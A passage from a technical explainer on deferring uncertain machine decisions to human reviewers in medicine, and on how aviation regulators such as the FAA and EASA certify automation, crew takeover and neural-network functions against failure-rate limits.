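The same experiment shows that clinicians find the deferred decisions harder even when they work without the model. They got 76% of treatment decisions right where the model's scores were mostly correct, and 62% where the scores were mostly wrong. The average, weighted by the number of decisions in each group, is about 73%. A hospital that put this average into the total-error equation would assume that people get 27% of deferred decisions wrong. The measured error rate was 38% without the model and 45% when clinicians were told that the model was deferring.

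Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found the same overlap on a very different task, deciding whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their model deferred about 1% of the images. They showed 80 of these to 198 people recruited online, choosing the images so that the model had misread exactly half. When people saw no prediction, their accuracy was about chance (50.5%) on the images the model had misread and 66.3% on those it had read correctly.

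Individually, the volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti photographs were correct about 96% of the time. They had far more practice than the online recruits, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups. But people and machines would plausibly fail on the same photographs, since a distant animal behind tall grass is hard for anyone to spot. Deferral works best when people can easily judge the cases that are hard for the machine, and there were few such cases in either experiment.

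### Rare diseases

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of exams. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

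The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily practice, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session where half the exams had cancer. All six readers in that session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily practice, so those seven were clearly visible. False alarms rose from 20% in practice to 27% in the session, although that difference could be chance. Evans and colleagues think that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before they call something a cancer, and stop searching sooner. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the same difficulty for baggage screeners looking for prohibited items.

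One reading took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory, so they differed in more than the number of cancers. A perfect comparison isn't possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with cancer in 1% of cases would need thousands of normal exams. But the difference in setting probably doesn't explain the result, since people would normally be expected to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

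The rare-target effect has a mixed influence on deferral. A machine that clears healthy women makes cancer more common among the remaining exams. In the mammography simulation of Bernstein and colleagues, the share of exams sent to radiologists that show cancer is 2.2%, nearly triple the share among all exams. This should help the radiologists a little, as the researchers assumed. We can't tell how much from the experiment by Evans and colleagues, which tested only cancer rates of 1% and 50%.

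A checker who re-reads the exams the machine cleared, looking for missed cancers, faces the opposite problem, because cancer is so rare among them that she almost never finds one. If she misses 30% of the cancers there, as the radiologists did in ordinary practice, her audit will underestimate the machine's misses by 30%.

A maker can also overestimate its reviewers by testing them on a set in which half the patients are ill. Such a set needs few cases, but in this experiment it would have shown radiologists finding 88% of cancers, when they found 70% at work.

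### Seeing the machine's answer

A machine that defers a case has usually produced an answer already, and a designer has to decide whether to show it to the human reviewer. Showing it risks automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves without checking it.

Bondi and colleagues asked each participant to judge 20 photographs with the model's prediction, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

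When the model's prediction was wrong, people who saw only that prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on these images averaged 50.6% in the other conditions. When the prediction was correct, seeing it instead of no message raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. The prediction was correct for half of the images, so it did more harm than good overall.

The researchers attribute this to what people thought without help. People already agreed with about 70% of the model's correct answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, so wrong predictions could change more people's answers than correct ones could. People also followed the model more often when they were unsure of themselves. Deferral makes this worse because it selects the cases on which people are likely to be unsure.

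People's accuracy rose from 58.4% with no message to 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred, perhaps because they realised that the image was difficult and looked more carefully. This seems to conflict with the respiratory-failure experiment, in which a similar message came with more missed treatments.

The two baselines differ, though. In the photograph experiment, people who saw no message on an image still knew they were working with a machine and saw its messages on other images. Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with cases that clinicians treated before hearing of the machine. Their machine also withheld one score while showing others for the same patient, whereas the photograph experiment had no partial answers. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their findings will hold for other data or for people with more expertise. The safest course for a designer is to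 hide the prediction on a deferred case and to test the wording of the message on the people who will receive it.

### When deferral still helps

Deferral can improve the overall result even if people do worse on the deferred cases. In the respiratory-failure experiment, clinicians who saw the remaining, mostly correct scores got 83% of those decisions right, up from 76% without a machine. There were 107 such decisions and only 28 with withheld scores. Combining the two groups gives roughly these totals:

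| | Correct treatment decisions over all 135 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without a machine | 73% |
| Clinicians who saw every score | 75% |
| Clinicians who saw the scores with 28 withheld | 77% |

So the machine helped overall, and it helped more when it withheld its bad scores. Withholding would help less with a real machine, which would have to estimate which scores were bad. The total also gives equal weight to a missed treatment and an unneeded one.

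The photograph study began with a more optimistic simulation, in which Bondi and colleagues used the volunteers' old labels to calculate that deferring 1% of images would be more accurate than either the model alone (97.2%) or a typical volunteer alone (96.1%). The experiment suggests that the gain would be very small. The model was right on 57.7% of the 1,297 images it deferred from a test set of about 150,000. People as accurate as the recruits were without seeing a prediction would get about 60% of those images right, a net gain of about 25 correct answers. Experienced volunteers would probably do better, but the simulation alone could not have revealed the difference.

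A newer study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compares several ways of adding software to a service in which two people normally read each exam. In one modelled arrangement, the software replaces the second reader on some exams, which reduces the reading workload by 37% and recalls by 12.2% and still finds every cancer that routine screening found. Another reduces the workload by 44% but misses one cancer that the two readers had caught.

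These results are good, but they support a more cautious arrangement than full deferral, because one person still reads the exams on which the software replaces the second reader. They also come from modelling. In live use, the software instead prompted additional reads, which found more cancers but increased workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. Later trials and approvals of screening software are discussed with the rules that regulators apply to them.

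### Running out of reviewers

So far the reviewers have had as much time as they needed. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases an hour and defers 5% of them, or 50 an hour. Five reviewers who can each judge 12 cases an hour have a capacity of 60, so they keep up. If the deferral rate rises to 10%, 100 cases arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 320 cases are waiting, and the same five people would need more than five hours to clear them even if no new ones came in.

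Delays start well before the limit of 60 cases an hour, because cases don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. If arrivals are random and review times vary as much as queueing theory usually assumes, the average wait settles at just under four minutes for 50 cases an hour and about 27 minutes for 58. The wait grows this much when the deferral rate rises from 5% to 5.8%, even though the reviewers still have slightly more capacity than work.

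Deferrals also tend to surge when careful review is most needed. When Sadib and colleagues moved their thyroid policy to a second dataset, the radiologists' share of the images doubled just as the machine's recommendations became less reliable. A hospital staffed for the original share would have had far too few radiologists.

It could then let the cases wait, which is dangerous if some are urgent. It could ask the reviewers to hurry, which in the example above means giving each case three minutes instead of five. Or it could lower the confidence cutoff so that the machine decides more cases, but the added cases would be ones that fell below the original cutoff.

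Ordinary reading speeds are a poor guide to how many staff a hospital needs. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian screening, estimates reading time at 30 to 60 seconds per mammogram. Most of those exams are normal, and deferred ones are likely to take longer. For the Serengeti photographs, Bondi and colleagues estimate one second for an easy image and five to ten for a difficult one. If a machine clears three quarters of the cases, and each remaining case takes twice as long as an easy one, it saves 60% of the reading time instead of 75%. The Norwegian study also found that halving the screen-reading would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their time on other tasks.

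Many of these reviewers are already busy. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a hospital where radiologists reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year, or about 400 a day, and warns that unexpected surges strain the usual practice of reading films in the order they arrive. A deferral queue handled in order of arrival has the same weakness, because an urgent case waits behind every routine case that came in earlier.

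### Including the reviewers in the test

READY, the framework behind the clinical-audit comparison of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, treats the reviewers as part of the system. Chatrath and colleagues split their 750 audit cases in half. On the first half, they looked for the confidence cutoff that needed the least human review while machine and reviewers together beat the target by five percentage points. They then applied that cutoff unchanged to the second half. A system qualified only if a cautious estimate of the joint success rate, the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, reached the target.

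The extra five points were necessary. Across 16 machines and a range of targets, 95% of the chosen cutoffs qualified with this margin, but only 46% did without it.

The human half of the calculation is much weaker because the researchers assumed that reviewers get 90% of the deferred audits right, whichever cases the machine sends them. They repeated the whole procedure with other values to see how much the results depend on this assumption.

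| Assumed success of reviewers | Average share of cases needing review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 39% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 76% |

Less accurate reviewers get more cases because the joint success rate still has to reach the same target. If the reviewers make more mistakes, the machine has to make fewer, so it can keep only the cases on which it is most confident. At 80% reviewer accuracy, well over half of the combinations of machine and target sent every case to a person. This also worsens the capacity problem, because a team that makes more errors when tired or hurried would need a higher deferral rate to meet the target, which would make its queue even longer.

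Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest human success rate at which each machine would still qualify. With a joint target of 76%, that rate is 81% for GPT-5.4, 68% for Sonnet 5, and 66% for GPT-5.5, the lowest of any machine. Clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment were right on only 55% of the decisions the model handed to them. This shows that 90% is not a safe default, though it doesn't show that the audit systems would fail, because the clinicians' task was different.

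Better reviewers can't make up for every machine's weaknesses either. GLM-5.2 sent only 11% of cases to people and failed to qualify even when those people were assumed to make no mistakes, because the result depended almost entirely on the 89% it decided itself. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported only a handful of different confidence levels, and no available cutoff met the target with the margin unless every case went to review, so it qualified only with people deciding everything.

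A maker could replace the 90% with a measurement by giving reviewers deferred cases with known answers. If they got 270 out of 300 right, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that their success rate is at least about 87%, and use that lower figure. The reviewers would have to work under their usual conditions, including the real display and queue, without knowing which cases were tests. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar use of their hidden mammograms for routine quality checks. They needed nine months to insert 100 cases without making cancer noticeably more common among the mammograms, so 300 would take more than two years at that pace.

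## What does aviation certification demand of automation and of the pilot behind it?

For large airliners, the FAA considers how each failure would affect the aircraft, limits how often a failure with that effect may happen, and decides whether the manufacturer may rely on the crew to handle it. A hospital can measure how often its reviewers are right, or assume a figure and see what follows, but aviation regulators set no such figure for pilots.

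The central rule is section 25.1309 in title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to almost everything installed on the aircraft, including the autopilot. Its latest revision, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes one way to comply. Manufacturers may propose another, but they must still comply with the rule.

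### Limits on effects

A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it, given the phase of flight and conditions such as bad weather. The manufacturer works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned, and grades the result. The last column of the table shows how many occurrences each limit would allow in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 90,000 hours.

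| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Occurrences in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (for reference only) | 90,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 900 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 9 |
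| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 |

Failures with no effect on safety have no probability limit. The other limits apply to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 different catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophe about once in ten million hours. The FAA treats the limits as orders of magnitude because component failure rates are imprecise, so a calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still be acceptable for a catastrophic condition.

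The table sets limits according to a failure's effects and doesn't include the system's accuracy. The failure of a position light, which regulations require, may be only minor, while a malfunction of an autopilot, which they don't require, can be catastrophic. The same malfunction can also belong in different classes. If the autopilot suddenly pushes the nose down, the crew has room to recover at cruising altitude but may not at 100 feet. Two malfunctions that occur equally often can therefore have permitted rates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

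A complicated system may have only a few failure conditions. The FAA gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. It can fail only by raising false alerts, giving misleading information or losing the ability to predict windshear. A scan-reading machine could raise a false alarm, miss a disease or give no answer. The aviation approach would give each of these failures its own severity and limit, whereas an accuracy threshold combines false alarms and missed diseases into one number.

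The FAA also stops manufacturers from averaging a brief risk over a long flight. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. Averaged over a five-hour flight, that would be 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for a catastrophic failure. But the manufacturer has to divide by one hour, which gives five times the limit.

### No single failure

A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however rare that condition is. The FAA tells aircraft makers to assume that any one component will fail during any one flight, regardless of its probability, and to design the aircraft to survive the failure. A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable person would agree won't happen, but makers may not use probabilities to argue for it.

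Makers usually meet this requirement with backups. If two channels fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if both depend on one sensor that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, they will fail together at least 10,000 times as often. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. A loss of electrical power or the same maintenance mistake on both channels can also make them fail together.

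This would be a problem for a machine that uses a confidence cutoff to guard against its own mistakes. The confidence score usually comes from the same network as the answer, so both can be wrong together, as they were on medical images from new sites. If such a mistake could destroy an aircraft, the maker would struggle to show that the answer and the deferral fail independently. The maker would have a better chance with a separate monitor that has its own sensors.

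### Why a calculation isn't enough

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour by flying. That would take about three billion hours without the failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, using the same calculation that gives 299 error-free cases to support a claimed error rate of 1%. Manufacturers instead estimate the rate from the failure rates of the components and an analysis of how those failures combine.

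The FAA first attached numbers to these assessments in 1982, when aircraft systems were becoming more complex. It intended the numbers to supplement engineering judgment, and still does. Meeting the numerical limits provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. For catastrophic failures, a calculation alone is generally insufficient because its inputs and methods are too uncertain. The maker must also justify its assumptions and data, and may support its case with inspections, tests or experience with similar equipment. For a very simple and conventional installation, experienced judgment may be enough without a calculation.

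Component failure rates are also a poor guide to design mistakes. A pump may wear out at a fairly predictable rate, but a software mistake causes a failure every time the triggering situation arises. Developers can find such mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. Complex systems have too many possible states for that, so developers use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. They check that the requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the system meets them. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous the process has to be.

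The FAA recognises DO-178, an industry standard for software. Following it gives the regulator confidence in how the developers worked, but doesn't produce a measured error rate. The next section discusses how well machine learning fits this approach.

### Hidden failures and broken warnings

A latent failure is one that happens without anyone detecting it or any alert going off. It resembles a silent error, but it may do no harm until something else goes wrong. For example, a backup may be broken for weeks before it is needed.

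The FAA requires makers to eliminate, as far as is practical, latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Makers must limit how long any remaining latent failure can go unnoticed. One accepted way is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can go unnoticed below 1 in 1,000. A warning circuit that fails once in a million hours would reach this limit after 1,000 hours without a check.

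The 2024 revision specifically addresses catastrophes that take two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. If the hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of already being present, the other may occur at most about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the other failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the chance of the hidden one must be below 1 in 10,000.

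The same reasoning applies to the warnings that prompt the pilot to act. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the probability that it occurs while the warning is broken must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as at least a major failure condition unless the maker can show otherwise. It also asks makers to assess false alerts and prefers automatic monitoring to periodic crew checks wherever reliable monitoring is practical.

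### When a maker may count on the crew

Credit for human action is the risk reduction that may be counted in a safety assessment because a person is expected to respond. In aviation, this credit can change the severity assigned to a failure condition. A malfunction that would destroy the aircraft if the crew ignored it might be classified as only major if the crew can reliably disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

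Before relying on a crew action, the maker should verify that

- the warning really exists, with sensors and logic that detect the problem in every relevant phase of flight and operating condition;
- the crew will recognise the warning; and
- the crew can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time.

The FAA expects makers to consult pilots and human factors specialists about this and to consider in-service experience. In complicated situations, they may have to confirm the specialists' judgment in a simulator or in flight. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks, and the flight manual has to describe it.

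A warning that requires immediate action should be what the FAA calls "rousing". It should also come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the catastrophe, because even a perfectly reliable warning is useless two seconds before impact.

The maker also has to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the condition may count as unsafe, which triggers the rule's requirements for warning the crew. If the crew might not complete the response in time, the maker has to identify which tasks or systems need to change. Retraining pilots may be part of the answer, but the maker may not use crew action "in lieu of appropriate system design", so it can't rely on the pilot to make up for an unreliable autopilot.

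Assessments of this kind include crew error but do not assign it a probability, because the FAA does not currently consider such calculations feasible. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew performs the required action satisfactorily. The manufacturer therefore receives either full credit for the crew's action or none. The clinical-audit study instead assumed a numerical success rate for its reviewers, and lowering that rate sent more cases to review.

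Some failures rule out this credit because they leave the crew so overloaded or physically distressed that its members can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. The hazardous class includes such failures.

### How reliable would the crew have to be?

Suppose an automation failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and is catastrophic only if the crew doesn't respond effectively. The FAA doesn't assign a probability to crew error, so the following calculation is an illustration, not the FAA's method. The same invented fleet as before would have 900 of these failures.

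| Chance that the crew doesn't respond effectively | Catastrophes per flight hour | Catastrophes in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 |

A crew that handled 99 out of 100 failures would leave the catastrophe rate 100 times above the limit. To meet the limit, crews would have to mishandle fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 surprise trials in which every response succeeded. No manufacturer could realistically arrange that many, and the FAA, understandably, doesn't require such a number.

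Under the FAA's method, the same failure would be classified as catastrophic if the maker received no credit for the crew's response. It would then occur 10,000 times too often, and if a single component could cause it, the design would be unacceptable however rarely that component failed. If the maker shows that the warning is clear, the response is simple, and the only remaining effect is a significant increase in workload, the failure is classified as major and passes. This yes-or-no judgment about the crew raises the limit by a factor of 10,000, to 10⁻⁵.

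The FAA's approach has some merit. An invented human error rate would make the calculation look more precise without improving safety, whereas the maker must examine the actual warning and task to answer the qualitative questions. The approach is most convincing when the failure is obvious and the pilot can respond with one thumb movement, and less so when pilots have to work out which of several systems has failed. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), a statement of principles for approving highly automated aircraft, acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures "do not consider the range of pilot behavior and performance".

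A manufacturer can ease the crew's task by making the automation fail less often. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, crews would need to respond effectively only 99 times out of 100. Even with a pilot behind it, the automation has to be very reliable, because pilots can't plausibly contribute the whole factor of 10,000.

### Switching off and overpowering an autopilot

Relying on the pilot to take over assumes that the pilot can disengage the automation. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) describes a quick disengagement control on each pilot's control wheel. A pilot must be able to use it with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers, and should be able to find it without looking. Disengagement must set off a visual and an audible warning, even if the pilot disengaged the autopilot deliberately. The sound should continue until someone silences it, for example by pressing the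 disengagement control again.

If the maker's assessment of a failure in the control that disengages the autopilot shows that pilots need another way to do it, a switch on the mode panel may be acceptable, but pulling a circuit breaker is not. If the maker claims that pilots could land by overpowering an autopilot that stays engaged, it has to demonstrate this in flight.

Pilots may push against the autopilot without switching it off first, perhaps to avoid another aircraft suddenly in the way. The autopilot should normally disengage when a pilot pushes hard enough to show that he means to overpower it, but not when he bumps the control column while getting into his seat. On some aircraft types, the FAA has found a 25-pound threshold suitable outside the approach phase.

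If the pilot pulls gently and the autopilot stays on, the automatic trim may gradually adjust the tail to oppose the pull. The aircraft could then pitch sharply when the autopilot disengages. The rule forbids an override from creating a potential hazard, so the maker has to prevent this response or deal with it another way.

The pilot must also be able to manage the aircraft when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions, disengagement must cause no more than a minor disturbance. In rare or abnormal conditions, a larger disturbance is acceptable, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, strength or alertness. If the autopilot is holding an aircraft that is badly out of trim, the FAA wants the pilot to be warned before it disengages, which it calls "bark before bite". An autopilot that silently compensates for ice on the wings until it can't continue gives no such warning.

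### One second or three

The autopilot rule forbids dangerous deviations from the flight path, but it assumes that the pilot begins to correct them "within a reasonable period of time". The 2014 circular contains figures for that period. (The FAA has since amended it, and the current edition is *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*.)

To test a malfunction, the maker introduces it in flight or in a simulator under the least favourable conditions, such as the worst combination of weight, speed and flap setting. The test pilot waits until an ordinary pilot would recognise the problem, then waits a further set time before starting to recover. This extra delay represents the reaction time of a pilot who wasn't expecting the failure.

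| Phase of flight | Assumed time from recognition to the start of recovery |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Just before touchdown, for example below 80 feet | No delay |

The FAA attributes the differences to how attentive the pilot is likely to be. On approach, it assumes the pilot is watching the aircraft carefully. These test assumptions don't establish how fast airline pilots respond to a real surprise.

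They also leave out the time before recognition. For a sudden, hard malfunction, the FAA normally expects makers to add at least one second for it. A slow malfunction is harder to time, and the circular acknowledges that a slow roll in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant period unless the bank angle triggers an alert. In the upset that investigators began looking into in 1991, the aircraft was already banked steeply when the crew noticed. Takeover time runs from the failure, so it can be far longer than three seconds even if the pilot reacts in one second.

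The FAA examines pilots' reaction time closely on approach because small differences in timing have a large effect near the ground. In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft is descending at 12 feet per second when a malfunction starts increasing its rate of descent by 10 feet per second every second. The pilot then pulls up at half a g, about the strongest recovery the FAA considers appropriate for this kind of test. If the pilot starts two seconds after the malfunction, the aircraft loses about 75 feet before it stops descending. If the pilot starts after four seconds, it loses more than 210 feet.

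The maker sets a minimum height for using the autopilot on approach, based on the worst malfunction found in the safety assessment. The height lost when that malfunction is tested must leave an acceptable margin above obstacles. If pilots took longer to respond, the minimum height would have to be higher, so the assumed response time limits where the autopilot may operate. Redundant autopilots can reduce or remove this dependence on the pilot's response during automatic landing.

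The FAA also wants an evaluation of whether pilots can intervene adequately in any autopilot failure on approach that is likely to occur more than once in ten million hours, or that would be hazardous or catastrophic without their intervention. Here, too, the evidence concerns whether a pilot can intervene adequately, and the maker doesn't have to estimate how often pilots would fail to do so.

### Putting response times on record

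Two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, examined in a later section, drew attention to what manufacturers assume about pilots. Werfelman (2019) reported in *‘A Gap’* that the US National Transportation Safety Board had called on the FAA to reconcile the assumptions in design certification with the experience of real pilots.

Section 115 of the 2020 U.S. Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act concerns system safety assessments. The FAA says its 2024 circular follows that section's instruction to emphasise that manufacturers must clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times to those failures.

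This requires the maker to document a response time, which is a weaker demand than requiring it to measure one. A maker could write down "three seconds" based on the old test assumption. But once the number is on record, the regulator can ask where it came from and compare it with simulator trials or incidents in service. That would be much harder if the response time were only implicit in the judgment that the crew will cope.

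The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) had a working group review the safety recommendations that followed the accidents. The group's twelve topics included assumptions about flight crews, pilot response time and representative pilots. Using representative pilots matters because an experienced test pilot who knows a failure is coming may respond much better than the pilots who will eventually fly the aircraft.

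### Four kinds of automation

The rules described so far mostly concern automation that a pilot monitors. In its 2025 framework, the FAA proposed four categories for the wider range of systems now in development. The categories apply to individual tasks, because an aircraft may automate one task completely and another only in part. The FAA considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements.

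| Category | Who can perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise the automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The pilot, with help from the automation | Yes |
| Supervised | The automation or the pilot | Yes |
| Alternative | The automation or the pilot | No, while the automation is operating |
| Autonomous | Only the automation | No |

A conventional autopilot that at least one pilot has to monitor is supervised automation. The pilot must be able to notice when it performs badly and correct it or take over. Autonomous automation has to recognise and handle every possible operating condition by itself, because the pilot has no way to perform the task.

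Alternative automation comes closest to a machine with a fixed share of the work and a human fallback. Nobody has to supervise it while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task when it doesn't. A machine that clears low-scoring mammograms and leaves the rest to radiologists divides the work in much the same way.

The FAA's definition only partly matches a confidence cutoff. The definition includes no percentage and divides the work by operating conditions, which a maker might be able to describe in advance, for example by limiting a system to certain weather or airspace. A confidence cutoff divides the work case by case, using a score that can be wrong. A system that handles 95% of flights also doesn't qualify as alternative automation if it fails without warning on some flights, because it would need supervision on those flights.

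Alternative automation also needs a different kind of handover. The one- or three-second delays assumed in tests suit pilots who are already monitoring the aircraft. A pilot who has been properly relieved of supervision may be busy with something else and would need time to find out what the aircraft is doing before acting. If the automation could reach its limits in flight, the maker would have to design for that longer delay or ensure that the system stays safe in the meantime.

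The framework doesn't specify how long that delay should be. The FAA describes it as an initial step and leaves detailed criteria for later, although the category will be an important factor in how reliable the automation must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. Those qualifications may be hard to maintain. The FAA warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to do the task themselves when it is unavailable. If alternative automation covered 95% of flights, a pilot would practise the task on only one flight in 20, when conditions were unsuitable for the automation.

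## Can a function with a measured error rate be certified for aircraft?

Regulators in Europe and the United States have begun to accept methods for certifying functions with a measured error rate, such as a neural network trained to recognise runways. So far they have kept these functions out of jobs in which a mistake could destroy the aircraft. An accuracy figure does little to show that a function meets aviation's safety limits, because accuracy is measured in errors per decision and the limits are set in failures per flight hour.

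### Converting accuracy into failures per hour

Suppose a camera system decides once a second whether there is an obstacle ahead, and is 99.9% accurate. It makes 3,600 decisions an hour and gets 3.6 of them wrong. If every error were catastrophic, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow

**10⁻⁹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ errors per decision**

That is an accuracy of 99.999999999972%. The system would have to make 3.6 billion times fewer errors than it does.

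Handing the uncertain cases to a person barely narrows this gap. The *ShiftGuard* image classifier misclassified 8 of the 5,000 images on which it was most confident. A camera system that classified only half of its frames, with that error rate, would still make about three errors an hour, and a person would have to judge the other 1,800 frames each hour.

One wrong frame rarely matters, because an aircraft can't go far off course in a second. A designer could have the aircraft swerve only after the system reports an obstacle in five consecutive frames. If false reports occur independently in one frame out of 1,000, the chance of five in a row is 10⁻¹⁵, which gives about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² false swerves an hour at one frame per second. On that assumption, a mediocre detector with a simple filter would seem good enough for the most dangerous job on the aircraft.

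But consecutive frames look alike, so if low sun or a dirty lens produces a false report in one frame, it will probably produce one in the next. If that happens 90% of the time, the system is still 99.9% accurate, but its errors come in bursts that last ten frames on average, with one burst about every three hours. Two thirds of the bursts last at least five frames, so the aircraft swerves unnecessarily about once every four hours.

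The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so a maker has to measure how errors cluster. A faster camera wouldn't help much, because frames taken closer together are even more alike. The filter also delays real warnings by four seconds, which matters a lot near the ground.

A second, independent detector can help more. If it vetoes 999 of every 1,000 false swerves, the rate falls to about one in 4,200 hours. But if the sun causes both detectors to fail in 1% of the bursts, false swerves will still occur about once every 420 hours, however good the second detector is otherwise. To reach 10⁻⁹ false swerves per hour, the two could fail together in only about one in 240 million bursts.

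### How far testing can go

A maker could try to avoid these assumptions by testing the finished system. The table shows how much failure-free testing it would take to support each of aviation's limits with 95% confidence.

| Effect of the failure | Limit per hour | Testing without a failure | Time needed with 100 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 hours | 30 hours |
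| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, described this problem for ordinary software in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that a tester who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another T hours without one at t/(t + T). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The chance of no failure in the 90 million hours flown by the previous section's hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft is about one in 90,000.

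Recorded flights and simulators produce test cases far more cheaply than new flights do. But a million frames from 20 approaches to the same airport are closer to 20 tests than to a million, and a simulator contains only the hazards its developers thought of.

For conventional systems, manufacturers rely on component failure rates, development assurance, redundancy and limits on what a function may do. Development assurance is much harder for trained neural networks.

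### Why the software rules don't fit

Programmers write ordinary aviation software from written requirements, and reviewers trace each part of the code back to a requirement. Testers then check that their tests have exercised all of the code, which helps reveal parts that nobody asked for or tested.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describes why requirements, tracing and coverage checks don't work for a neural network. A network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes down what it should do with each image. Its inner workings are numbers that people can't interpret or trace to a requirement. The coverage check becomes meaningless because every image exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

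Once a developer has trained and frozen a network, it produces consistent outputs for similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The common description of such systems as nondeterministic is therefore misleading. The difficulty is knowing in advance which inputs will produce wrong outputs.

Hazard analysis has a related weakness. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, explains that the usual methods were developed for physical components that break. Fault trees, for example, show how component failures combine to cause an accident. They are poorly suited to accidents that happen when a working machine, a person and an unusual situation interact. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway hasn't broken, so an engineer who looks only for broken parts might miss the danger.

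### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had to address this problem when applicants proposed using neural networks in small aircraft. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. It required applicants to meet the objectives in EASA's first guidance on machine learning.

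The central idea of that guidance is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to data and training. The developer first defines the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the function must work. For a runway detector, these might include the types of runway, the range of distances and the weather. The developer then collects and labels data covering the domain, and keeps the training data separate from the data used for the final test.

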